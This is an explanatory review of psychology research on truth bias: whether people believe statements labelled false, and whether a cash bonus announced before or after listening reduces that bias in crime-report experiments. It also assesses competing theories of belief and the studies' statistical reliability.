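# Financial Stakes, Their Timing, and Truth Bias in Judging False Claims

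## What is truth bias, and why do people believe statements marked as false?

Truth bias is the tendency to believe what other people say. It usually serves people well, since most of what they hear is accurate and checking every remark would take more effort than it saved. The bias does harm when it persists after a warning. People who have been told plainly that a statement is false still let it influence their judgement, and they may remember it as true minutes later. Psychologists have documented the influence of discredited information since the 1970s but still disagree about its cause. The cause matters for predicting whether people resist false statements better when they stand to gain by it, for example through a cash bonus. Such predictions have a new application because companies now pay people to judge the answers of AI systems, some of which are persuasive but wrong.

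Much of the recent evidence comes from a single task in which participants listen through headphones to reports of two armed robberies, each a little under two minutes long. In each report, a man and a woman take turns telling one continuous story. Participants know beforehand that one speaker gives only true information and the other only false information, which the instructions describe as coming from unrelated cases. Each report contains 27 true statements and seven false ones. In one report, the false statements all make the crime look worse (for example, the robber used violence), and in the other they all make it look milder (for example, he had a good record). Without them, the two robberies are about equally serious. After listening, participants propose a prison term for each robber, rate him on scales such as dangerousness, and take a memory test.

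Pantazi, Klein and Kissine (2024), in *The Achilles’ heel of the truth bias?*, used this task to test the effect of money, after two earlier rounds of experiments without it. Throughout, they took two measures of truth bias:

- Severity gap = average severity towards the robber whom the false statements blacken, minus average severity towards the robber whom they excuse.
- Memory bias = share of false statements remembered as true, minus share of true statements remembered as false.

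A listener who disregarded everything the unreliable speaker said would treat the two robbers alike, and the severity gap would be zero. In the memory test, participants see 24 statements per report (four true, four false and 16 that never appeared) and label each one true, false or new. Memory bias is the percentage of false statements labelled true minus the percentage of true statements labelled false, because an inattentive listener makes both kinds of error. In *Is justice blind or myopic?* (Pantazi, Klein and Kissine, 2020), for instance, professional judges labelled 25% of the false statements true and 5% of the true ones false, a memory bias of 20 percentage points.

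People who misremembered more false statements as true also tended to show a larger severity gap, but the correlations were modest, between 0.30 and 0.42 in five samples. Three of the samples came from *The Power of the Truth Bias* (Pantazi, Kissine and Klein, 2018) and two from the 2020 work. Having both measures is useful because a person could remember which statements were false and still feel harsher towards the robber those statements made look worse, or could forget the labels without much effect on the sentence they gave him.

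An explicit label makes this a strict test because participants don't need to know the subject or be good at spotting lies. They only need to be willing and able to use a cue that is always there. Pantazi and colleagues acknowledged in 2020 that the cue has one weakness. The false statements name the defendant and the victim to keep the story coherent, so listeners may have found it hard to believe that these statements came from another case. Some of what looks like bias could be reasonable doubt about the instructions.

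Two better-known effects resemble truth bias. The illusory truth effect is the tendency to judge repeated statements truer than new ones. It doesn't require statements to be labelled, and researchers measure it by comparing repeated with unrepeated statements. Mattavelli, Bianchi and Motterlini (2025) list conditions under which other researchers have still found it, including when statements contradict what people know, when statements are marked as false, and when people are paid for accuracy. Truth bias and the illusory truth effect may both arise from familiarity, since a statement heard once already feels more familiar than a new one. In research on lie detection, "truth bias" refers to a different effect, in which people who watch speakers and guess which of them are lying call too many of them honest. Nobody tells those participants who is lying, so their errors reflect both trust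 and an inability to tell who is lying.

### Three accounts of belief, and what each implies about money

The field's most influential theory comes from Daniel Gilbert and his co-workers. In *Unbelieving the Unbelievable*, Gilbert, Krull and Malone (1990) took from Spinoza the idea that people accept a claim in the act of understanding it and reject it only afterwards, if at all. They contrasted this Spinozan model with Descartes's view that people can understand a claim without judging it, and then accept or reject it.

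They explained the difference between the Cartesian and Spinozan minds with a library. In the Cartesian library, the librarian puts a red tag on every work of fiction and a blue tag on every work of nonfiction, so a new book without a tag is visibly unclassified. In the Spinozan library, the librarian tags only the fiction, which saves a lot of work if most of the books are nonfiction. But a new novel there looks like nonfiction until someone has read and tagged it. If both librarians finish their work, an outsider cannot tell the systems apart. If they are interrupted, the Spinozan librarian will mistake untagged novels for nonfiction, but never nonfiction for novels.

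Under the Spinozan model, money could not prevent the first, automatic belief. A bonus could only make the listener try harder at the second step, rejecting the statement, and it should fail whenever distraction takes away the attention needed to do so.

In the Cartesian model, by contrast, accepting and rejecting are two outcomes of the same assessment. A bonus that makes people assess more carefully should therefore lead them to mistake fewer false statements for true and fewer true statements for false. A reduction in only one of these errors would need a further explanation, such as a change in how people guess when they are unsure.

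The third account treats belief as a default that people can override. Kissine and Klein set it out in 2013, drawing on the idea of epistemic vigilance from Sperber and colleagues, who argued in 2010 that humans must have evolved mental checks against deceit and honest error because language exposes listeners to both. These checks take effort, so in a mostly cooperative setting it makes sense to use them only when something calls for it. Pantazi and colleagues proposed that high personal stakes can be one trigger. If this account is right, money should reduce the bias. If the checks also work on statements as they come in, money should reduce it more when people know about the money beforehand.

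Timothy Levine's truth-default theory similarly holds that people presume honesty until something makes them suspicious, but it concerns how they judge a speaker's intentions. In the crime-report task, participants already know which speaker to distrust, so the question is whether they believe the content anyway.

### What distraction does

In 1990, Gilbert, Krull and Malone ran a test that the library story suggests. They told 35 students that the experiment would teach them Hopi words, but the words were invented. A computer showed each statement, such as "A twyrin is a doctor", for eight seconds and, after a pause, usually showed the word "true" or "false". On four of the 12 statements that counted, a tone sounded three-quarters of a second after the verdict appeared, and the student had to press a button at once. Later the students labeled each statement as true, false, never seen, or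 seen without a verdict.

Interruption had little effect on memory for true statements, with 58% correct when interrupted and 55% when not. For false statements, it reduced correct answers from 55% to 35%. Students called 33% of the interrupted false statements true, compared with 21% of the uninterrupted ones, but interruption did not make them more likely to call true statements false. Of the statements they had never seen, they called 8% false and only 3% true, so they were not simply answering "true" when in doubt.

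A Spinozan mind should show this asymmetry, but the evidence is thin by present standards. Each student saw only two interrupted false statements, and the rise from 21% to 33% was not statistically significant at the usual 0.05 threshold (p = 0.067). Without interruption, students made the two errors about equally often (21% and 22%), so by the memory measure they had no truth bias.

A second experiment tested whether it matters when people learn that something is false. Twenty students, 18 of whom were included in the analysis, saw smiling men and were told either before or after each face whether the happiness was real. Interruption again hurt memory only for the false cases, where accuracy fell from 65% to 35%, and the order made no detectable difference. Gilbert and colleagues concluded that people cannot make themselves sceptical even when they know that a falsehood is coming. If so,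 little could be done in advance to prevent the initial belief. But the experiment was unlikely to detect an effect of order, because each student had only one interrupted trial for each combination of verdict and order. In a third experiment, students who had learned facts about an imaginary animal, the glark, were more likely to call a false statement about glarks true if they had speed-read it about ten seconds earlier.

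Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone (1993), in *You can't not believe everything you read*, moved from single sentences to stories and devised the first crime-report task. Participants read two reports that scrolled across a screen, with true statements in black and false ones in red. Half of them also had to watch a stream of digits and press a button at every 5. According to an account on the website Read the Sequences, distracted readers sentenced the criminal to 5.83 years on average when the false statements excused him, and nearly twice as long when they made him look worse. Undistracted readers gave 6.03 and 7.03 years respectively. Distracted readers also misremembered more false statements as true, without a matching increase in errors about the true ones. In a further experiment, participants read about a college student and had to decide whether they liked or disliked him. Time pressure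 replaced the digit task and had the same effect as distraction.

The Spinozan model still has defenders. The philosophical paper *Belief: Dumb, Cold, & Cynical* lists several from the past dozen years and adds its own argument in support, that people later use information they took in while distracted as a premise in their reasoning, as they do with beliefs. *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* applies the model to AI, using it to explain why hurried readers might accept what a chatbot tells them about their health.

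### Evidence that people can withhold belief

One criticism of Gilbert and his co-workers is that they chose statements that are uninformative when false. Learning that a twyrin is not a doctor leaves open almost everything else it could be, whereas learning that a man does not own a television gives some idea of what he is like. Hasson, Simmons and Todorov (2005), in *Believe It or Not*, suspected that people store the second kind of falsehood directly, as a fact about an unusual man, and need no fragile "false" tag. They showed 20 students faces with statements marked true or false and interrupted some of them with a tone. Interruption damaged memory for falsity when a statement was uninformative if false ("this person drinks tea for breakfast"), but not when it was informative.

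Their other experiment tested whether people initially believe a statement when they understand it. Sixteen students read a statement about a man, such as that he thinks things turn out for the best, and then decided as fast as they could whether a string of letters was a word. They recognised a related word like "optimist" in 626 milliseconds on average after a statement marked as true, and in 721 milliseconds after one marked as false. When they did not yet know whether the statement was true, they took 698 milliseconds. If understanding a statement meant believing it, this time should have been close to the time for true statements. The samples are tiny, but the result is a direct counterexample to the claim that people believe whatever they understand.

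Richter, Schroeder and Wöhrmann (2008), in *You don’t have to believe everything you read*, objected that invented words, glarks and fictitious suspects give readers nothing to check against. In their four experiments, readers had relevant beliefs and rejected false assertions efficiently even when distracted. False assertions also slowed "yes" responses in a task unrelated to meaning. They called this an epistemic Stroop effect, after the finding that people are slow to name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. Richter and colleagues also rejected the Cartesian model. They argued that readers have to test a sentence against what they already know in order to picture the situation it describes, so some checking accompanies understanding from the start.

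They also drew on an experiment by Schul, Mayo and Burnstein (2004) that fits the vigilance account well. Participants classified words as nouns or adjectives after seeing either a face they had learned to trust or one they had learned to distrust. When they distrusted the face, seeing a word first helped them classify its opposite, such as "full" after "hollow", more than it helped them classify a near-synonym. Suspicion apparently brought the opposite of the message to mind within a tenth of a second. A recent review, *Knowledge and Distrust May Go a Long Way*, gathers other findings of spontaneous disbelief.

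Plausibility also affects which errors people make. *The Role of Plausibility in Acceptance of Novel Propositions* (Vorms, Harris and Hahn, 2019) repeated the Hopi experiment with plausible and implausible statements about the real world. Participants showed the usual pattern with plausible statements, mistaking false ones for true more often than true ones for false, but the pattern reversed with implausible statements. *Plausibility matters* (Vorms, Harris and colleagues, 2022) points out that if people accepted every new proposition before assessing it, plausibility would play no part in that initial acceptance.

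The experiments against automatic belief show that people can reject falsehoods quickly when they have something to go on besides a label. This applies less to the crime-report task than one might expect, because its participants have only the label. They know nothing about the robbers, so background knowledge cannot help, and everything in the reports is plausible. Gilbert and his co-workers also deliberately picked statements whose falsity would suggest nothing about the truth, the same kind of uninformative falsehood that gave Hasson's students trouble.

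In *Descartes Versus Spinoza*, Street and Richardson (2015) argued that forcing participants to choose between "true" and "false" compromises the evidence, because undecided participants must still pick one. *Processing of veracity cues* reports that Street and Kingstone found no bias once participants could answer "unsure", and that Nadarevic and Erdfelder attributed the bias to guessing, with memory for "true" and "false" labels equally good. In a follow-up by Nadarevic and Erdfelder, distraction harmed memory for both labels when the statements were trivia. When the statements were nonsense, it harmed only memory for "true", the opposite of what the Hopi experiment would suggest.

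The memory test in the crime-report task has no "unsure" button, so guessing may well inflate the memory bias. A general habit of answering "true" cannot fully explain the bias, because participants who mislabelled new statements called them false more often than true. But someone who recognises a statement and has forgotten its label might still lean towards "true". The severity gap is harder to attribute to guessing, because participants set a prison term instead of choosing between true and false. A participant with no opinion about the false statements has no reason to give one robber a longer term than the other.

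### Bias without distraction

In the 1993 study, even undistracted readers gave the criminal whom the false statements made look worse a year more in prison than the one they excused. Gilbert was interested in the effect of distraction, and Pantazi and colleagues noted in 2018 that many of those studies did not directly test whether undistracted people were biased. They therefore repeated the task in French with students in Brussels.

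In their first experiment, 74 students heard the reports, and half of them had to count every form of the verb *avoir* ("to have") as they listened. Both groups judged the robber more severely when the false statements made his crime look worse, and the gap was about the same size in each group. Students who counted verbs confused true statements with false ones, and old statements with new ones, more often on the memory test, but they were not more biased towards remembering false statements as true. A sample of this size would have revealed an effect of distraction as large as the one in 1993, though it might have missed a small one.

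The second experiment, with 43 students, returned to crawling text, now in green and red, and to a search for the digit 5. The bias again appeared with and without distraction. However, the students responded correctly on only 18% of the digit trials and may have largely given up on them, which weakens the evidence about distraction. The result is still evidence that undistracted readers are biased.

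The excess of true statements over false ones could also explain these results. If 27 of 34 statements are true, a listener who loses track of a label will usually be right to guess "true". Pantazi and colleagues used equal numbers of true and false statements in a third experiment with 43 students and still found both the severity gap and the memory bias. In their fourth experiment, another 43 students read a short summary of each crime and then separate statements rather than a continuous story, each with the word "true" or "false" printed beneath it. Each statement was labeled true for some students and false for others, in case the false statements were simply easier to believe. The memory bias vanished overall, though a small one remained for statements that had been true in the earlier experiments.

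That result partly reconciles the two bodies of work. The Hopi experiment also used isolated statements, and its uninterrupted students were unbiased too. People may remember a label more easily when it belongs to one sentence on a screen than when the sentence is part of a coherent story. Pantazi and colleagues suggested that people may store separate statements together with their labels, or may take coherence as a sign of truth, but they tested neither explanation.

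They also concluded that the bias arises after people understand a statement, when they remember it without its label or rebuild the story from what they recall. On that view, a listener might reject a claim on hearing it and believe it an hour later. This would explain why Richter's experiments found rapid rejection while theirs found biased sentencing. The inference is indirect because it rests on finding no effect of distraction, and none of the four experiments measured belief at the moment of hearing.

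### Accountability and professional experience

If people can override a default of belief, some motivation should lead them to do it. Before anyone tested money on this task, Pantazi and colleagues tested social pressure. In their 2020 study, 71 psychology students played trial judges in three groups. One group learned before hearing the reports that they would have to justify their verdicts to the experimenter on camera. Another learned this after the reports but before giving a verdict. The third did not expect to justify their verdicts. The design came from a 1983 experiment by Philip Tetlock, in which announcing accountability beforehand removed a different bias, the undue weight that people give to the evidence they hear first.

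Here accountability did not help at either time. All three groups judged the blackened robber about one point more severely on a ten-point scale, with no reliable difference between the groups. The early announcement seems to have harmed memory. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the students' sensitivity, meaning how well they told true statements from false, averaged 0.91 in the group without accountability, 0.88 in the group that learned of it late and 0.79 in the group that learned of it early. The prospect of the camera may have used up attention that the early group needed for listening. All three groups leaned towards answering "true", to a similar degree. With about 24 students per group, the experiment could have detected only a large benefit, so a modest one remains possible.

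The second part of the study tested 42 professional judges from courts in a European capital, who averaged nearly ten years of experience. Their memory bias was, if anything, slightly larger than the students', and it did not shrink with experience. They proposed 2.3 years for the robber whose crime the false statements made look worse, and 1.18 years for the one whose crime they made look less serious.

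That last comparison needs care because the researchers removed 13 extreme answers before the analysis, all from the 41 prison terms for the excused robber. The removed terms were probably long, since the remaining ones average little more than a year, and if so, removing them widened the gap. The memory results do not depend on this step, so they are better evidence that experience gives no protection.

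The table compares the results using Cohen's *d*, which expresses a difference in units of standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

| Experiment | People analysed | Severity gap | Memory bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pantazi and colleagues, 2018: two voices | 74 students | 0.57 undistracted, 0.48 distracted | 0.52 |
| 2018: coloured text | 43 students | 1.00 undistracted, 1.35 distracted | 0.65 |
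| 2018: as many false statements as true | 43 students | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| 2018: separate statements | 43 students | not applicable | 0 |
| Pantazi and colleagues, 2020: accountability | 71 students | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| 2020: professional judges | 42 judges | 0.34 | 0.59 |

One research group produced all of these figures using closely related materials, so they are stronger evidence of the bias in this task than in general.

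In 2020 Pantazi and colleagues interpreted the failure of accountability and experience to reduce truth bias as a sign that people are unable to avoid it. They adopted Klaus Fiedler's term "meta-cognitive myopia" for a general human weakness in which people readily use the information in front of them but hardly notice where it came from or whether it is sound. A real jury may be unwilling to ignore inadmissible evidence because it could well be true, but nobody has that motive for relying on a statement marked as false. If the listeners in these experiments could not use the labels, however, a reward for using them should have helped no more than the camera did. Money reduced the bias in the bonus experiments of 2024, which is hard to reconcile with inability and fits the idea of a default that people can override.

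## Does a bonus reduce truth bias, and does it matter when the bonus is announced?

In 2024, Pantazi and colleagues published two experiments in which the promise of a bonus reduced truth bias in the crime-report task. The second experiment also varied when people learned of the bonus. Those told before listening were less biased than people offered no bonus, while those told afterward were about as biased as people offered none. The default account of belief predicts this pattern. The evidence that an early bonus reduces truth bias is fairly strong, though less precise than the published figures make it look. The evidence that a late bonus has no effect is weaker, because it comes from a single group of people who could not go back to what they had heard.

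### The laboratory experiment

Seventy-two Belgian volunteers, on average 21 years old, came to a laboratory in sessions of up to eight and worked alone in computer booths. They had responded to flyers, emails and social media posts for a study of "language and communication" that paid between 5 and 15 euros. They listened to the two recorded robbery reports that Pantazi and colleagues had used in 2018. Some participants heard a man give the true information, and others heard a woman give it. Half of the participants started with the report whose false statements made the crime look worse.

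The researchers asked all participants to listen as carefully as possible and told them they would have to propose a fair prison term for each robber, taking into account the correct information for and against him. All participants received 5 euros for coming. The bonus group expected another 5 euros per report for proposing a fair term, so they could triple their pay. Both groups knew in advance what they would have to judge, so any difference between them should reflect the money rather than a different understanding of the task.

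Pantazi and colleagues describe no rule for deciding which prison terms were fair, and they paid all 72 people the full 15 euros regardless of their answers. The experiment therefore tested how people behave when they believe fair answers will earn them money. It doesn't show how they would behave after several rounds of seeing which answers earned money.

After listening, participants chose a prison term of up to ten years for each robber. They also rated, from 0 to 7, how strict the sentence should be, how dangerous the robber was and how likely he was to offend again. The severity gap combines all four judgements. Without the bonus, the gap was 0.74 points, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true values that fit the data) of 0.29 to 1.20. With the bonus, it was −0.02 points (−0.46 to 0.40).

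The two gaps differed significantly when compared directly. This test matters more than the separate results because a significant gap in one group and a nonsignificant gap in the other do not establish that the groups differ. The printed p-value is 0.025, but the test statistic beside it corresponds to about 0.015, so the printed value looks like a slip that understates the evidence. Combining the two intervals suggests that the bonus cut the gap by between 0.1 and 1.4 points. A cut of 0.1 would hardly matter in practice, while a cut of 1.4 would be larger than the control group's whole bias. The gap with the bonus was about zero, but a gap of 0.4, more than half the size of the control group's, would also fit the data, so some bias may remain.

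The memory results are less convincing. The two groups together labelled 66% of the old statements correctly and confused true with false on 14%. In the control group, participants mistook false statements for true more often than the reverse, by 4 percentage points. In the bonus group, the difference was zero. Each person saw only eight true and eight false statements, so 4 points is about a third of a statement per person. The three-way interaction between group, type of statement and type of answer, which tested whether the bonus changed the pattern, was not significant (p = 0.065). Pantazi and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the bias had disappeared from both memory and judgement.

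Some of these memory figures must also be wrong. The reported memory bias is 4 points in the control group and 0 in the bonus group, but 8 for all participants together, and an average cannot be larger than both of the numbers that go into it. The test statistic for the control group is also about twice as large as its confidence interval implies. If the 4 points are correct, this control group had an unusually small memory bias to begin with, compared with 20 points for the professional judges in the 2020 study, who heard similar reports. The first experiment is therefore decent evidence that a bonus changes judgements, but only weak evidence that it changes memory.

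Two features of the design allowed other explanations. The advertisement had mentioned up to 15 euros, so people in the control group may have felt cheated on learning that they would get 5, and listened less carefully. Their disappointment would then explain the difference between the groups, and the bonus itself would have had no effect. True statements also outnumbered false ones by almost four to one, which may have encouraged people to assume that what they heard was true. The researchers changed both features in the second experiment.

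### The online experiment

For the second experiment, Pantazi and colleagues recruited participants through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. These participants were older than the students (average age 29), and more of them were men than women. The advertisement mentioned only the basic fee of 3 euros. The reports now had equal numbers of true and false statements. The audio was available only for a limited time, so everyone heard each report once.

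Participants were in one of four groups:

- No bonus: they expected only the basic fee.
- Early judgement bonus: before listening, they learned that they would get 3 euros for each fair prison term.
- Late judgement bonus: they learned of the same offer after both reports had ended, but before they judged the robbers.
- Memory bonus: before listening, they learned that they would get extra money for remembering correctly which statements were true and which were false.

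As in the laboratory, the bonus could triple a participant's pay, and the researchers eventually gave everyone the maximum, here 9 euros. They did not vary the amount in either experiment, so the results do not show how small an effective bonus could be.

The memory-bonus group served to separate the effect of money from the effect of the goal it rewarded. Earlier research suggested that people forming an impression of someone remember more about that person than people trying to memorise the same facts. A bonus for a fair sentence might therefore reduce the bias by making people think harder about the robber. If a bonus for remembering also reduced the bias, money would be the likelier cause.

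The table gives the main results, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. Memory bias is in percentage points.

| Group | Severity gap | False statements remembered as true | Memory bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 1.14 (0.82 to 1.45) | 30% | 16 (13 to 19) |
| Early judgement bonus | 0.47 (0.13 to 0.81) | about 19% | 1 (−3 to 5) |
| Late judgement bonus | 1.25 (0.87 to 1.63) | 30% | 11 (8 to 14) |
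| Memory bonus (early) | 0.84 (0.47 to 1.21) | 24% | 7 (2 to 11) |

The 19% is a calculation from the printed differences between that group and the other three.

The early judgement bonus again reduced the severity gap, this time by 0.67 points, and the two intervals in the table put the reduction between about 0.2 and 1.1. The reduction in the laboratory was similar, at 0.76 points. The bonus seemed to abolish the gap in the first experiment but left two-fifths of it in the second because the online participants without a bonus had a larger gap to start with. They may have had a larger gap because they heard more false statements. Online participants with an early bonus still judged the blackened robber more harshly than the excused one, and the interval for their gap excludes zero.

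The early judgement bonus had a clearer effect on memory than it had in the laboratory. People with this bonus remembered about 19% of the false statements as true, compared with 30% for people without a bonus, a difference of about one statement in the eight each person saw. Memory bias was close to zero in the early-bonus group, and this time the three-way interaction was highly significant.

Part of that fall in memory bias, though, came from people remembering more true statements as false. Subtracting the memory bias from the share of false statements remembered as true gives the share of true statements remembered as false, which was 14% without a bonus and about 18% with the early judgement bonus. Pantazi and colleagues did not find this small increase significant, but it accounts for about 4 of the 15 points by which the memory bias fell. The other 11 points came from people remembering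 fewer false statements as true.

The late judgement bonus did not improve judgements. The severity gap was 0.11 points larger in that group than in the group without a bonus, a difference well within chance. People with the late bonus also misremembered false statements as true exactly as often as people without a bonus. Their memory bias was 5 points lower only because they misremembered more true statements as false. They did so for about 19% of true statements, compared with 14% in the group without a bonus, a significant difference.

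Results for the memory bonus were mixed. People in this group remembered 24% of the false statements as true, compared with 30% in the group without a bonus (p = 0.030). Their severity gap was also 0.30 points smaller, but the interval for that difference runs from about −0.2 to 0.8, which includes zero. Pantazi and colleagues treat the memory bonus as a success on both measures and conclude that money reduces truth bias whether people aim for fair judgements or accurate memories. Before collecting the data, they registered a plan to run a Bayesian analysis if the ordinary tests showed no difference between the memory-bonus group and the control group. They later dropped it because they considered the difference robust. The difference was robust on the memory test but not on the severity gap, where the Bayesian analysis would have been useful.

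Strangely, people with a bonus for remembering had a larger memory bias than people with an early bonus for sentencing. This could be the impression-formation effect that the researchers had in mind. It could also be chance, since the difference in how often the two groups mistook false statements for true fell just short of significance (p = 0.054). The task order also differed, with the memory-bonus group taking the memory test first and the early-bonus group judging the robbers first.

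The bonus also mainly affected judgements of a different robber in each experiment. If money helps people ignore false statements, they should become milder towards the robber those statements make look worse and harsher towards the one they excuse. In the laboratory, the bonus mainly made people milder towards the first robber, while online, the early judgement bonus mainly made them harsher towards the second. Pantazi and colleagues find this puzzling and suggest that the added false statements in the second experiment may have been more neutral, or that the different instructions for the control group may have shifted its judgements. The severity gap is still the right measure of bias, because it compares two robbers judged by the same people, so an overall drift towards harshness or mildness cancels out. But the discrepancy is a reason not to claim that false statements have been shown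 to lose their influence in both directions at once.

### Does the difference come from timing?

The most informative comparison in the second experiment is between the early and late judgement bonus groups, because they had the same goal, offer and order of tasks and differed only in when they learned of the money. The late group's severity gap was 0.78 points larger (interval about 0.3 to 1.3), and that group mistook about 11 percentage points more of the false statements for true ones.

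Comparisons with the group that had no bonus are less clear-cut. Half of that group took the memory test before judging the robbers, and half took it afterwards. Participants in the group were also instructed to concentrate on either accurate judgements or accurate memory. The group was therefore a reasonable benchmark for both kinds of bonus, although its conditions did not exactly match those of either bonus group.

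The late-bonus group also helps rule out one explanation of truth bias, that unpaid participants know which statements are false but don't bother to take this into account when they choose a prison term. The offer of money just before the judgement should have given people a reason to bother, but they were still biased. Pantazi and colleagues make a related argument about participants who guess an experiment's purpose and play along. Unpaid participants might let the false statements sway them to please the researchers, but people offered a late bonus had a financial reason not to.

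The late bonus could have only a limited effect, however, because the reports were over and participants could not listen again. A participant who had lost track of which speaker said that the robber was violent could think harder about it, but could not recall a detail they had never stored. Pantazi and colleagues conclude that high stakes cannot undo the effects of false information once people have processed it. A safer, narrower conclusion is that money did not help people correct a judgement when they had only memory to rely on. With a transcript or a recording, a late bonus might have led them to check, and could then have worked as well as an early one, but the experiment did not test this.

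The second experiment also had no group with a late bonus for remembering. The late bonus rewarded fair prison terms, and a person can try to be fair without going back over the story and asking who said what. A reward for naming the true and false statements would have prompted that search. If people still had some trace of the speaker's voice in memory, such a reward might have helped them recall it. The experiment therefore tested two kinds of early bonus but only one kind of late bonus, and the conclusion that stakes must be high during listening depends on that one late bonus.

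The late bonus had no visible benefit, but the interval for its effect on the severity gap includes reductions of up to about 0.4 points, which would be a third of the bias in the group without a bonus. The late bonus may still have been half as effective as the early one, but the results are hard to reconcile with it being equally effective.

The early bonus was in force during both listening and judging, and nobody heard the reports expecting a bonus and then learned that it was off. The poor results of the late bonus suggest that money adds little at the judging stage by itself, so most of the benefit probably arises during listening. But people may need the bonus at both stages, for instance because those who listened carefully also need a reason to use what they noticed.

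The timing result seems to conflict with Pantazi and colleagues' 2018 view that the bias arises at recall, since one might then expect a reward at recall to help. The two findings are compatible if listeners usually store the label weakly or not at all, and this has no effect until they need the label. An early bonus would then work by making people store the label or leave the false statement out of the story they are building. A late bonus would not help because the label would already be missing.

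The result also bears on Gilbert's conclusion that warning people of a falsehood in advance does not make them sceptical. Everyone in the crime-report task gets such a warning, and the unpaid groups were still biased, but people who were also offered money were considerably less so.

This doesn't refute the Spinozan model, which allows a bonus to strengthen the second step, rejection. Rejection may be easiest in the seconds after the statement, while the speaker's voice is still fresh in memory. Pantazi and colleagues see their results as a challenge to the model, but they grant that it would still hold if people offered a bonus had succeeded mainly by ignoring the unreliable speaker. Neither experiment measured what people believed as they heard the statements.

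### How far to trust the numbers

The first experiment was probably too small. Pantazi and colleagues based their sample size on a 1991 study by Robin Hogarth and others, who rewarded people for performance on a different cognitive task. With 20 people per group, that study found a difference of about 0.9 standard deviations between those with and without incentives, a large effect. Only 68 participants would be needed for a 90% chance of detecting an effect of that size. The researchers now acknowledge in a footnote that the 0.9 figure probably overstates the effect of incentives. If the true effect were a medium one of 0.5 standard deviations, an experiment with 72 people would detect it only a little more than half the time. Small experiments that do find an effect also tend to exaggerate it, because only the larger estimates reach significance.

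The second experiment shared some of this problem, since the researchers based its sample size on the effect they found in the first. But it had about four times as many participants, and the researchers registered their plan in advance. Its estimate for the early judgement bonus was reassuringly close to the first experiment's. If participants split evenly, each group had about 72 people, which was enough to compare an early bonus with none but rather small for comparing one kind of early bonus with another.

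In both experiments, each participant judged each robber in four ways. Someone who believes the false statements will tend to show a severity gap on all four, so the four gaps are not independent evidence. The statistical model allowed for some people being harsher than others overall, but not for some being more easily swayed by false statements. Models of this kind usually produce confidence intervals that are too narrow. How much too narrow depends on how closely a person's four gaps agree, which can't be determined from the published figures.

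If the intervals should be 50% wider, the advantage of the early judgement bonus over no bonus on the severity gap would no longer be significant in either experiment, and the difference between the early and late bonuses would barely remain significant. A simpler analysis using one average gap per person would avoid this problem.

The memory analysis has a similar weakness. It turned each answer into three observations (whether it was correct, whether it confused true with false, and whether it was "new"), so 16 answers from each of 287 people became 13,776 data points. But the interval for the early bonus's effect on false statements remembered as true runs from 6 to 16 percentage points, and it would exclude zero even if it were twice as wide. The online memory test is therefore the best single piece of evidence that an early bonus reduces truth bias, rather than the results for the sentences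 that the bonus was supposed to improve.

The article also contains several slips. For the severity gap in the second experiment, the printed test statistics are 3.07 for the group without a bonus and 7.47 for the group with an early judgement bonus. The intervals imply roughly the reverse, so the two values were probably swapped. In the memory results, the late-bonus and memory-bonus groups have the same test statistic, 4.09, although their estimates differ. Pantazi and colleagues state that the severity gap varied across the four groups but report no test of this. Taken at face value, the intervals in the table imply a p-value of about 0.01 for that variation.

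Even the number of participants is uncertain. The abstract gives 284, the number the researchers had calculated they would need. They report recruiting 287, which fits the memory analysis, but the counts of men, women and people of unreported gender add up to 290. None of these discrepancies changes the direction of any result, but they are a reason to rely on the estimates and their intervals, which mostly agree with one another, and not on the individual test statistics.

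### Earlier attempts and replication

The laboratory experiment was done some time before it was published. *False Words Seem True*, a doctoral thesis (Pantazi, 2017), had already reported that a bonus for accurate judgements eliminated the bias in both judgement and memory. *The Truth-Bias Is Not Moderated By Cognitive Load*, a conference poster (Pantazi, Klein and Kissine, 2019), also described a single experiment in which financial incentives reduced the bias. These are most likely reports of the same experiment and should not count as separate evidence.

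In her thesis, Pantazi tested money fourth, after three other factors that might make listeners more vigilant. In the first study, participants learned that the speaker was a defence lawyer or a prosecutor, which might have made them suspect a motive to mislead. The next two studies tested accountability and professional experience. None of the three factors reduced the bias. If none of four factors has a real effect, chance alone will still produce at least one result as strong as the laboratory finding (p of about 0.015) around 6% of the time. This is a reason to discount the first experiment on money somewhat, but much less of a reason to doubt the second, in which the researchers set out to test the one idea that had worked.

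To explain why money reduced truth bias when accountability did not, Pantazi and colleagues suggest that people become vigilant when they have something to gain or lose themselves, and that the stakes for others, such as the robber awaiting his sentence, have less effect. This might explain the results for professional judges, whose decisions mostly affect other people. It is less persuasive for the students who expected to defend their verdicts on camera, since they personally risked embarrassment. The researchers list reputation and self-esteem among the stakes that still need testing.

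Money and accountability may also differ less than they seem to. The accountability experiment was small enough to have missed a benefit as large as the one money produced. A direct comparison would need to test both treatments in one experiment, with the same reports and measures, and neither the 2020 nor the 2024 work did this. However, announcing accountability early appeared to harm students' memory, while announcing a bonus early had no similar effect, which is some sign of a real difference.

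The data and analysis scripts for both experiments are public, so other researchers could correct the misprints and refit the models without recruiting new participants. As of December 2026, no independent team appears to have published a replication of either experiment. All the evidence that money reduces truth bias in this task comes from one research group, which used two versions of the same pair of robbery reports.

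## What does the money change: attention, memory or the threshold for belief?

The early bonus could have reduced truth bias in several ways. Listeners may have tried harder at everything. They may have raised their threshold for belief, demanding more support before believing any statement. They may have stored the label "false" more firmly with each statement from the unreliable speaker, or stopped listening whenever that speaker talked. Or the bonus may not have changed their beliefs and only made them less ready to answer "true" in the memory test.

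The memory test helps to separate these explanations because it offers three answers and includes statements that neither speaker made. Each explanation implies a different pattern of answers, except that a higher threshold and a habit of avoiding "true" imply the same one.

| Explanation | True statements | False statements | New statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| More effort on everything | More called true | More called false | More called new |
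| Higher threshold for belief | Fewer called true | Fewer called true | Fewer called true |
| Better storage of the "false" label | Little change | More called false, fewer called true | Little change |
| Ignoring the unreliable speaker | No loss, perhaps a gain | More called new, fewer called true | Little change |
| Habit of answering "true" less | Fewer called true | Fewer called true | Fewer called true |

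The sentencing results help distinguish the two explanations that look alike. In both experiments, the early judgement bonus brought the judgements of the two robbers closer together, which a habit confined to the memory test would not do. The habit therefore cannot be the whole explanation, though it may have inflated the memory results.

### Sensitivity and threshold

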